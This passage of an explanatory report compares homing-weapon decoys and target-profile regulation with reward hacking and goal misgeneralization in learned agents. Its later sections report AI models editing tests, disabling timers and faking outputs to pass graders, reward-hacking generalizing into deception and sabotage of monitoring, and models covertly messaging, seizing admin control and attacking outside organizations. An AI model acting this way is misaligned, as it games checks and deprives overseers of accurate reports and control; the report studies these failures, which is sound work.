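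Moore favoured faster retraining, with military users able to label new photographs themselves as soon as an enemy changed the look of its aircraft. If a fix took six months, she said, the enemy could put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again. This resembles the contest between flares and rejection rules, except that putting tyres on wings takes much less time than designing a new flare.

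Decoy makers face a similar problem when the other side has good sensors. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, warned in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone. He wanted decoys that also imitated an aircraft's "pattern of life", the activity that normally surrounds it. A recognition system that used this activity would have a narrower S, but it would need to watch the aircraft for longer than the last few seconds of a missile's flight.

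### Rules about target profiles

Retraining a weapon quickly may help it keep up with an enemy, but it also changes what the weapon attacks, which matters to people who want to regulate weapons through their target profiles. The ICRC objects that users cannot determine in advance who or what a weapon will hit when a generalized profile triggers the strike. Article 36 argues that a commander must at least know what kinds of objects fall within the profile, including those nobody wants to attack.

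A commander can learn fairly easily what sets off a mine triggered by a weight of 150 kilograms. For a learned profile, it may be impossible to say which features trigger recognition. Article 36 adds that the objects a classifier wrongly accepts may look nothing like the target to a person. A commander who knows that a heat sensor responds to engines can guess that lorries are at risk, but one who knows only that a classifier recognises tanks would have no reason to expect it to mistake an empty field in winter for one.

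Article 36 therefore proposed banning weapons whose profiles people cannot effectively understand, weapons that can change their own profiles after activation, and weapons that target people. Users of other systems would have to understand them and control where and for how long they operate. Engineers could still change a profile between uses if somebody had approved the new one for that weapon and the commander understood it. Moore's users could retrain their models under this rule, but they would need a way to test and approve the result before the enemy changed its aircraft again.

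Regulating what triggers a weapon has some precedent. Landmine negotiators have argued over anti-vehicle mines with fuzes so sensitive that a person might set them off, because these have nearly the same target profile as anti-personnel mines, which the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits.

Some people have suggested adding profiles of things a weapon must not attack, such as an ambulance. This would be a rejection rule, and Article 36 raises two objections to it. First, the law presumes that a person or object is civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas a list of protected profiles would in effect require civilians to look like something on the list. Second, if soldiers learned that a red cross stopped certain weapons from firing, they might paint red crosses on other things, which would endanger real ambulances.

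These ideas come up in United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the treaty's expert group (the GGE on LAWS) had concluded by May 2023 that states should limit the types of targets such weapons can engage. The group's December 2025 draft includes this limit among measures to make a weapon's effects predictable, along with limits on duration, area and the number of attacks. Under the draft, states should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including through machine learning during use. They should review any modification that has a significant effect on how a weapon identifies targets, and take steps against bias in data sets.

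In this report's terms, a limit on duration or area is a gate. A limit on types of targets could apply to either T or S. A state could promise to attack only tanks and keep that promise with respect to T, while using a classifier that also accepts harvesters. The limit protects harvesters only if somebody tests what the classifier accepts in places like those where soldiers will use it. The draft called for realistic simulations in operational environments but set no error rate.

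The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the group's later draft report as reflecting areas where states had converged. It asked for two further rules: a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and a restriction to "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature. A civilian lorry may become a military objective by carrying ammunition, which a camera may be unable to see. The restriction would therefore limit T to things whose appearance is at least some guide to whether they are lawful targets, but a classifier could still mistake a harvester for a tank.

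States have not agreed to make any of this binding. In March 2026, the chair of the talks said that states would realistically miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Russia and the United States were among those opposing new binding rules. In October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, treats the resolution as evidence of broad support for international controls. But the CCW works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a mandate however many countries support it.

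That happened at the treaty's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered the technology. The conference told the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

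## Misspecified objectives in learned agents

Unlike a target classifier, which labels one photograph at a time, a learned agent acts, observes the result and acts again, perhaps thousands of times. Its reward therefore has to cover whole sequences of actions.

Let R* be the *intended reward*, which scores every action in every situation as the designers would if they could judge them all. Let R be the *stated reward*, the formula they program. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its value under the stated reward, J(π), is the average total of R that an agent collects by following it, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. J*(π) is the same average for R*. The designers want a policy with a high J*, but they can only train for a high J.

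The reward used in training (R) corresponds roughly to a seeker's acceptance criterion (S), and the intended objective (R*) to the intended targets (T). But S only separates what the seeker accepts from what it rejects, while R ranks everything the agent might do. Training pushes the agent towards the top of that ranking, and so towards whatever R overrates most. In one racing game, an agent drove its boat in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track.

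### When a stated reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues define the problem by comparing two policies. R and R* are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ for which:

J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′)

The stated and intended rewards are unhackable on a set of policies if the set contains no pair, π and π′, for which switching from π to π′ raises the stated score and lowers the intended one. Ties do not count, so the stated reward R may give two policies the same score even if one is better under the intended reward.

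Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but R rewards only the attic.

| Policy | Stated reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The first policy scores higher under R and the second scores higher under R*, so this pair of rewards is hackable. If R rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is no longer hackable, even though R still omits the kitchen. A policy that scores higher than another under R now does so by at least one room. The kitchen can change the difference by only one room, so that policy scores at least as high as the other under R*.

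That argument fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on 60 per cent of days, and scores 0.6 under both rewards. Another cleans the attic on half of the days and the kitchen every day, and scores 0.5 under R and 1.5 under R*. The first policy now leads by only 0.1 under R, while the kitchen still adds 1 to the second policy's score under R*. Each reward therefore ranks a different policy higher, and the rewards are hackable again.

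Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal case. They assume that there are finitely many situations and actions, that the agent can reach every situation, and that the reward depends only on the current situation and action. If a set of policies contains an *open set*, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set must be equivalent on it. Roughly, a set of policies contains an open set if it includes a policy whose action probabilities we can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set. A trivial reward gives every policy in the set the same value, and equivalent rewards rank those policies in the same order.

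The set of all policies, including random ones, contains an open set. So if R is not constant and ranks even one pair of policies differently from R*, and R* is not constant either, the two are hackable. (The paper's abstract puts this more loosely, as if one of the rewards had to be constant.)

The reason is geometrical. A policy's value is a weighted sum over situations s and actions a:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

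Here F(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in situation s, with later occasions counting for less. We can treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and each reward as a slope across the space of points. If one slope rises to the north and another to the north-east, a step to the west-north-west goes up the first and down the second. Such a step exists whenever two slopes rise in different directions, and if the set of points is open, a small enough step stays inside it.

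Restricting attention to policies that score almost as well as possible under R, or to policies that are almost deterministic, does not help, because both sets contain open sets. But if the set of policies is finite and has at least two policies with different frequencies, then for any R* there is a non-trivial stated reward that is unhackable without being equivalent to R*. The reward for the attic and bedroom was an example. Designers who cannot write down R* would still find it hard to check that they had found such a reward.

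The theorem does not predict that hacking will happen. A single misranked pair of policies makes two rewards hackable, even if training would never come near that pair. The definition also counts policies that score badly on R and very well on R*. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict, and point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. In 1950, Saunders and colleagues made a claim about heat-seekers similar to the theorem, that a suitable decoy existed for any missile able to home on a given target.

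*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the definition in *Correlated Proxies* is more forgiving. Under this definition, a stated reward that correlates with R* is hackable only if the policy that maximizes the stated reward scores lower on R* than a reference policy, such as the agent's behaviour before optimization. If the cleaning robot used to clean 2 rooms a day and now cleans 2.5, R is not hackable, even though a perfect robot would clean 3. If it now cleans 1, R is hackable. This comes closer to what an owner would want to know, which is whether training made the robot worse.

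### Three kinds of error in a reward

How often a wrong reward does harm in practice is a question for experiments. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine wrong rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the video game Riverraid. They sort the errors into three kinds, which they explain with a city that wants to reduce congestion:

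- In *misweighting*, R measures the right things but gives them the wrong importance. The city wants short commutes and little acceleration, which adds to emissions, but penalizes acceleration too lightly.
- In an *ontological* error, R measures the same idea in a different way, such as average speed in place of average commuting time.
- In a *scope* error, R covers too small an area or too short a time. The city measures speed only on highways, and the congestion moves to local streets.

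The clearest result comes from the second kind. Agents controlled some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp, and the stated reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small neural networks merged into the traffic and slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and kept them there. The cars on the highway no longer had to make room, so the average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

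In an invented example, 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, all with 10 miles to go. If the car on the ramp joins immediately, all 20 travel at 50 miles an hour and arrive in 12 minutes. If it waits for an hour, the other 19 travel at 60 miles an hour and arrive in 10 minutes, while the waiting car takes 70 minutes. During the wait the average speed is 57 miles an hour instead of 50, but the average commute is 13 minutes instead of 12. Average speed stands in for commuting time here, much as propeller noise stood in for escorts in the T5.

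Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes, the largest between 100 and 10,000 times as big as the smallest. As the networks grew, the stated reward generally rose, but the intended reward fell in five of the nine cases.

| Kind of error | Rewards tested | Intended reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

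In four of the five cases the fall was sudden. Agents above a certain size behaved in a new way, as the cars on the ramp did, and this was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. The sudden falls most resemble the behavior of the early heat-seeker that followed an aircraft and a flare together until they were far enough apart, then turned toward the flare.

R and R* were strongly and positively correlated in most of these cases, even where hacking occurred, so checking whether the two usually rise together would not have caught most of them.

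In Riverraid, one misweighted reward did no harm as the networks grew, but longer training on it eventually lowered the intended reward. Another reward, given for surviving without shooting, worked well because larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints. However, some agents trained on it found a bug that held the plane still at the start while the game kept running.

Five in nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail, because the researchers deliberately wrote wrong ones. One of the five is also debatable. In the insulin task, R measured the patient's health risk and R* the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the researchers' prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for only about 4,200 units. A patient who could afford the insulin might consider this an improvement.

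### More capable agents since 2022

Pan and colleagues' 2022 result came from fairly small networks in simulators. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds mixed evidence on whether more capable language models exploit rewards more often. In a report from the coding company Cursor, they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models. They also generally did on a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, where the exception was Anthropic's Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models exploited rewards less.

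These studies used different tasks, and newer models differ from older ones in more than capability, since developers may have trained them to avoid the older models' exploits. Rogero finds clearer evidence that the exploits themselves have become more sophisticated.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that maximizes a fixed reward based only on outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind tends to produce catastrophe, meaning a result much worse than an untrained agent would achieve. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A very capable robot maximizing a reward that contains no information about what its designers want could rearrange the world to increase that reward.

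To prevent the catastrophe by improving the reward, the designers would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount would prevent it and still give valuable results. The proof assumes the reward stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically correct the reward. How much the result matters in practice therefore depends on whether people notice the problem in time.

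### The coin at the end of the level

In all these cases R differed from R*, but goal misgeneralization can happen even when the two are identical. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and picks up a coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that received 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else, which was exactly what the experimenters wanted to reward. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a few layouts. But in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

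The trained agent reached the coin reliably. When the experimenters then put the coin in random places, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

The agent still picked up many coins, because they lay in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study that trained an agent on 100,000 levels, found that the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. This is weak evidence that it had partly learned to seek coins, since a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin visible behind it.

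Two other studies support this reading. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment and found that the agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) examined such an agent's internal state and found signs that it did not represent the coin.

The agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. To find out, the original experimenters made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. A second network, the critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. The same training process had therefore produced a different proxy for the coin in each network. The most similar case among seekers is Skinner's pigeon, whose pecks at the training target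 would have been consistent with several different rules.

### The agent that followed an anti-expert

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a second case, in which the agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. The correct order was set at random each time. The agent gained reward for visiting the next sphere in that order and lost reward for visiting a wrong one, so R was again correct.

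Five spheres can be visited in 120 orders, and finding the right one by trial and error is slow. The trainers therefore included an expert partner, a simple program that visited the spheres in the right order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and carry on alone.

The researchers then replaced the expert with an anti-expert that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it from one penalty to the next and scored far worse than an agent acting at random. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following and explore.

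When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a failure of capability that did little harm. The agent that followed the anti-expert did more harm because it could still navigate well.

The case is more convincing than CoinRun in one respect, because another team had built the agent to study imitation and nobody had designed its training to go wrong. But the anti-expert was an artificial and deliberately hostile test. The agent most resembles the gulls in Skinner's story, which learned to follow any submarine from their experience with British ones.

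### Why a correct reward was not enough

In both experiments R and R* were the same, so they ranked every policy in the same order and could not be hackable. The problem comes from the situations in which training compares the policies. Suppose one policy goes to the coin and another goes to the right-hand end. On 100,000 training levels with the coin at that end, both score 10 every time, so the reward cannot favour the first policy, however accurate it is or however long training on those levels continues.

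If the coin is somewhere else in 2 per cent of the levels, or 2,000 of them, and the second policy still runs into it in about 55 per cent of these, the policy misses 900 coins and its average score falls to 9.91. Training can act on even this small difference. In the CoinRun experiments, an agent trained with the coin placed randomly in 2 per cent of levels went for the coin much more often in the tests.

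When two policies score equally, other factors, such as ease of learning, determine which one the agent learns. Moving right seems easier to learn than finding a coin. For the agent with the anti-expert, following had always been a good way to avoid penalties during training, which probably did little to teach it what to do when following caused them. Penalties can change the agent's habits while training continues, but afterwards they are only another observation.

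An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training includes some evidence against it. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a small grid world in which apples earn reward, monsters take it away, and shields earn nothing but destroy monsters on contact. One agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were therefore useful. It also ate some apples during training, so it had evidence of what earned reward. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone.

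The same thing can happen without any reward. The researchers showed a large language model, Gopher, ten worked examples of sums such as x + y − 3, each beginning with questions about the two unknown values. When they gave it 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" In every example, a good answer had included a question.

Researchers often describe a gap between what designers want and what they specify as a problem of *outer* alignment, and a gap between what they specify and what the system learns as a problem of *inner* alignment.

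### Language models and impossible tests

The boat agent had no general knowledge of racing, so it could not have known that its designers wanted it to finish the course. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have not removed the problem and can make it worse, even though they learn from a vast amount of text about what people want. The paper collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. Because the accounts were chosen for being surprising, they cannot show how common the problem is.

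Coding is a good place to measure misspecification. Developers often reward a model for code that passes *unit tests*, small programs that check the code's answers on known inputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that such checks are objective but narrow, because very different behaviours can get the same score. If a test checks 20 inputs, a working program passes, but so does one that only looks up the 20 right answers in a list.

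In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took short programming problems and larger repairs to real software and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, so that no solution could both pass the tests and do the task. In one problem, the correct answer to a test input was 2, but the new test required 3. The "one-off" version changed a single expected answer, and the "conflicting" version kept the original test and added one that contradicted it.

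The standard instructions told the models to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore broke the instructions. For the software repairs, the researchers also ran the known correct repair against the changed tests, and discarded any that it passed. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 show how much the conditions mattered:

| Task and conditions | Impossible tasks GPT-5 passed |
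|---|---|
| Short problems, one-off | 2.9% |
| Software repairs, one-off | 76% |
| Software repairs, conflicting | 54% |
| The same, with looser instructions | 66% |
| The same, with an option to hand the task to a person | 9% |
| Short problems, conflicting, with looser instructions | 92% |
| The same, with the standard instructions | 1% |

The models passed by editing the tests, returning an object that counted as equal to anything, tracking how often a test had called the program and changing the answer accordingly, or recognizing the test inputs and giving the answers the tests demanded. On the conflicting software repairs, Claude models and the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used all four methods fairly often.

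These figures leave out failed attempts to get round a test. Real tests also contradict their instructions much less often than these did. The tests were equally wrong under loose and strict instructions, but the rates were very different, so whether the models exploited a flawed test depended on much besides the flaw. The object that counted as equal to anything most resembles Foxer, which satisfied the T5's seeker without sounding like a ship.

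### When instructions made little difference

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports less success with instructions. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, did not design its tasks to be impossible. In one task, METR asked o3 to write a faster version of a calculation. The model wrote code that searched the scoring program for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled part of the timing, so the calculation appeared to take almost no time. This most resembles the Israeli jammer that sent a Styx missile pulses like those of the missile's own radar.

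Across METR's general collection of software tasks, an early version of o3 tried to exploit the scoring in 0.7 per cent of runs. On a set of AI research tasks the rate was over 30 per cent, and on one of these tasks o3 did it in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher on the research tasks because the model could read the whole scoring program, though those tasks may also have been harder. METR also thinks it may have missed some attempts.

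METR then added different sentences to the instructions for one task and ran each version 20 times. It counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to exploit the scoring. Rogero reprints the results:

| Added to the instructions | Runs with such a plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
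| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The difference between 80 and 70 per cent is only two runs out of 20 and could easily be chance. But no version came close to GPT-5's 1 per cent in ImpossibleBench. This may be because METR mainly told the model what not to do, while the strict instructions in ImpossibleBench also included a direction to stop and explain the problem. The models and tasks differed too. Even with the strict instructions, o3 exploited 33 per cent of the short impossible problems.

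The model's answers to questions make it hard to blame a simple misunderstanding. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the faster calculation fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its exploits did fit. (What such answers reveal about the model's goal is a separate question.)

METR also notes that a model receives no reward during an evaluation like this. Its behaviour there is evidence of what it learned earlier. Perhaps it learned to exploit tests during training, which would be reward hacking, and then continued when the instructions forbade it, which would look more like goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* separates the two by whether the agent scores well or badly on its training reward. To apply this distinction to o3, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI had rewarded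 it.

### Newer models and wider effects

Rogero's review covers several later cases. METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the scoring in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode test. In June 2026, Cursor used one AI model to review 731 attempts by another, Claude Opus 4.8 Max, to repair real software. The reviewing model classified 63 per cent of the successful repairs as the result of finding a known solution instead of working one out. A programmer at work would often be right to look up a known repair, so this result is better evidence of what the test measured than of harm to a user. The case most resembles the AIM-9P's flare tests, where a good result depended on whose flares the testers used.

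In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how learning to exploit rewards in training affects a model's other behaviour. According to Rogero's summary, which gives no rates, the model became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Anthropic then trained it further on human feedback, which removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. This partial success most resembles the case of the Soviet anti-tank dogs that learned to find mines but reportedly kept running under tanks.

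The most serious case in the review happened outside any planned experiment. For more than two months in 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system during training. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July. It removed their access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate. They then got onto the internet and attacked several organizations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests that OpenAI had given them. None of the recorded homing weapons did anything comparable, because a seeker can only accept or reject what it senses and has no means of searching for the people who test it.

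In an experiment published that same month, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, trained o3 further on descriptions of what users and developers preferred and what the grading program rewarded. They then tested it where human instructions conflicted with the grader. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on. Skinner's pigeons are the closest case, since they would eventually have stopped pecking at any image that no longer brought them grain.

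## What a seeker can be said to seek

People readily say that a torpedo seeks ships or that a trained agent wants a coin, but it is harder to explain what would make such a statement true. The physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow gave an influential answer in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), published eight months before the T5's first battle. They defined purpose in a way that allowed a machine to have one, and used a homing torpedo as an example. According to Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*, the anthropologist Margaret Mead later called the paper "the first great paper on cybernetics", the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

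### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues looked at what affects an object and what it does in return, and ignored how it works inside. They called its behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event, as when a torpedo hits a ship.

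By this test, many useful machines have no purpose of their own. A clock runs in an orderly way but does not move towards any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but somebody can also fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, was "intrinsically purposeful". It uses negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the object's course. The paper's examples differ in how they use such signals:

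| Kind of behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Not purposeful | A clock running |
| Purposeful, without feedback during the movement | A snake striking at a frog |
| Feedback without prediction | An amoeba following the source it reacts to |
| Feedback with prediction | A cat running towards where a mouse will be |

The T5, which steered towards the louder side, belongs with the amoeba. A missile that flies a collision course behaves more like the cat.

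Feedback can also increase an error if each correction is too large. Suppose a machine that steers towards a light is 10 degrees off course. If it corrects 80 per cent of the error each time, the error shrinks to 2 degrees and then to 0.4. If it corrects by 220 per cent, it swings 12 degrees to the other side, then 14.4 degrees back, and eventually misses. (The numbers are invented.) Rosenblueth and colleagues compared such swings to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient brings a glass of water to the mouth, the hand shakes more and more.

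Under their definition, these growing swings are a failure because the error is increasing. But the definition measures error from whatever object the signals come from. If a missile turns away from an aircraft and flies smoothly into a flare, the error falls to zero, and nothing in the definition makes the flare the wrong object. An early heat-seeker caught between an aircraft and a flare steered for a while towards a point in empty air.

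### Taylor's objections

Seven years later, the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the definition in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted that it relied on the undefined word "correlation", and that a motionless object would count as behaving if the things around it moved.

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on purpose in living things, describes two of Taylor's counterexamples. If a clock happened to break down at midnight on 1 January, its behaviour would count as purposeful because it would reach a definite correlation in time with another event. A roulette wheel, which the 1943 paper gives as an example of a machine designed for purposelessness, would also count as behaving purposefully if somebody added a weight to it.

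Goals that do not exist are also a problem for the definition. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry pointed out in 1918 that an animal or person can hunt for a pin when there is no pin, and a missing pin sends no signals. Similarly, if a crew fires a T5 into an empty sea, there is no ship for it to be correlated with, so we cannot use the definition to say what it was seeking.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply of the same year, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in the original paper. They gave way on the roulette wheel, now classing a weighted one as purposeful but passive, along with a compass needle. But they insisted that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act", not from the structure of the thing acting.

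They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to our analysis whether a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs was guiding the car. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, reprints the example.

A driver chasing a man and a machine built to steer at the man's coat may behave the same way while they follow him. If the man hangs his coat on a post and hides, a driver who hits the post will probably look around for him, but the machine will not. Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept this difference, since it shows in behaviour, but an observer would never see it if the man kept his coat on.

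Taylor agreed that the reply clarified their position but still rejected it. He explained purposeful behaviour by an agent's beliefs and desires, which a torpedo presumably does not have.

### Wiener's warning and the war

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discusses machines that learn, such as a draughts program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener argued that when a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for people to intervene, they should make certain before starting it that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire" and not just something that resembles it.

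One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner could go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Another is a machine that learns to fight from a war game, because nobody could survive enough real wars to train it. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine might win on points in a way that destroys the country. Wiener also retells W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death.

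These are all cases of objective misspecification. Many homing weapons also act too quickly for anyone to intervene after launch, but the evidence supports a narrower claim than that Wiener had them in mind.

The war shaped the 1943 paper. In September 1940 Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, to offer his services (Najafi and Galison, *The Ontology of the Enemy*, 2003). He and Bigelow then worked on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one.

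Wiener's wartime work was on a predictor, which helps to aim an anti-aircraft gun. The gunners choose the aircraft, and the shell has no seeker for a decoy to fool. The predictor had to follow a target but didn't have to recognise one, which may be why the 1943 definition is of so little help with wrong targets.

Parts of the theory are also older than the war. In 1915 Edwin Holt of Harvard imagined a swimming creature with a light receptor on each side. Each receptor controlled the fin on the opposite side, so the creature turned towards a light, much as the T5's paired hydrophones turned it towards a noise. By 1917 Perry and the psychologist Howard Warren had discussed speed governors and thermostats as possible cases of purpose. Wiener had studied under Holt and Perry, though Nahas calls the evidence that they influenced cybernetics limited and circumstantial.

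Wiener's 1960 article, like the 1943 paper, uses a neurological illness to explain a failure of control. A patient with ataxia may have healthy muscles but be unable to stand because they cannot sense their body's position. Similarly, people who cannot keep up with a fast machine may not know when to turn it off.

The texts show no such link between homing weapons and the warning. The 1960 article mentions neither a homing weapon nor the predictor. Its closest remark is that automata which do not learn were probably already in use for "push-button war". In *Cybernetics*, Wiener traced his warnings about automata to the book's first edition, published in 1948. In a 1949 essay, which Vice quotes, he already compared learning machines to a genie and called each degree of their independence "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes".

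Wiener may have known about decoys and not mentioned them because the subject was secret, but that is speculation. As far as the texts show, he used the homing torpedo to illustrate purpose and based his warning mainly on folk tales, factories and games.

The warning's own influence on AI safety is easier to establish, because some researchers cite it. For example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes it in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The LessWrong forum post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* notes a striking overlap with later discussions of AI risk, but this is evidence only of resemblance.

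### Wrong about aircraft or right about heat

Philosophers of mind faced a similar problem when they tried to explain how a thought can be about something and still be wrong. Fred Dretske proposed, roughly, that a mental state gets its meaning from what it reliably indicates. In the 1980s Jerry Fodor objected that such theories struggle to allow for error. Suppose a horse on a dark night makes someone think "cow". Cows and some horses both cause the thought, so perhaps it means "cow or horse on a dark night", in which case the thought was true. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because of the "or".

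An early heat-seeker presents a simpler version. We can describe what it seeks in at least three ways:

| What the missile seeks | It follows an aircraft | It follows a flare | It ignores an aircraft with no hot parts in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
| Aircraft or flares | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| Anything that satisfies S | Correct | Correct | Correct |

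The missile and its flight are the same in every row. If the missile seeks anything that satisfies S, it can be wrong only when it malfunctions.

Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* identifies a related fault in feedback theories of purpose. These theories attribute goals to systems that show *persistence*, correcting for disturbances, and *plasticity*, being able to reach the same end from different starting points. Bedau points out that a defective system can show both with respect to the wrong state, which the theories would then count as its goal. A missile chasing a flare also shows both with respect to the wrong object, even though it is not defective.

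### Intention, selection and cause

If the designers' intention determines what the missile seeks, it seeks aircraft, and following the flare was a mistake. Most people talk this way, and whether an engagement counts as wrong-target also depends on intention. But the same response can then be right in one case and wrong in another. The China Lake drones carried flares to attract the Sidewinder, whereas bombers later carried them as decoys. The same seeker could follow both kinds of flare for the same reason, and only the people's intentions would differ.

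Ruth Millikan and other philosophers look instead to the history of selection. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things because such things were usually flies, which fed the frogs' ancestors. On this view, a frog is after flies and makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. Fodor replied that if all the small, dark, moving things around those ancestors were flies, selection favoured catching flies and catching small, dark, moving things equally. The same problem arises when engineers select designs by testing them. The AIM-9P's tests, for example, could not distinguish a rule for rejecting all flares from a rule for rejecting only American ones.

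Defenders of this view can answer that only flies fed the frogs. Likewise, the US Navy kept the Sidewinder because it could bring down aircraft, not because it hit decoy flares. This answer works fairly well for aircraft in general. But the Navy valued hitting enemy aircraft, and the early seeker could not tell them from friendly ones.

We could also define the target as the cause of the seeker's response, which is heat from a small, bright source. This definition is the best guide to what the missile will do next, but under it the missile would almost never count as following the wrong target. It is also unclear which cause to choose, since the hot object, the radiation on the detector and the current in the wires all help to turn the missile.

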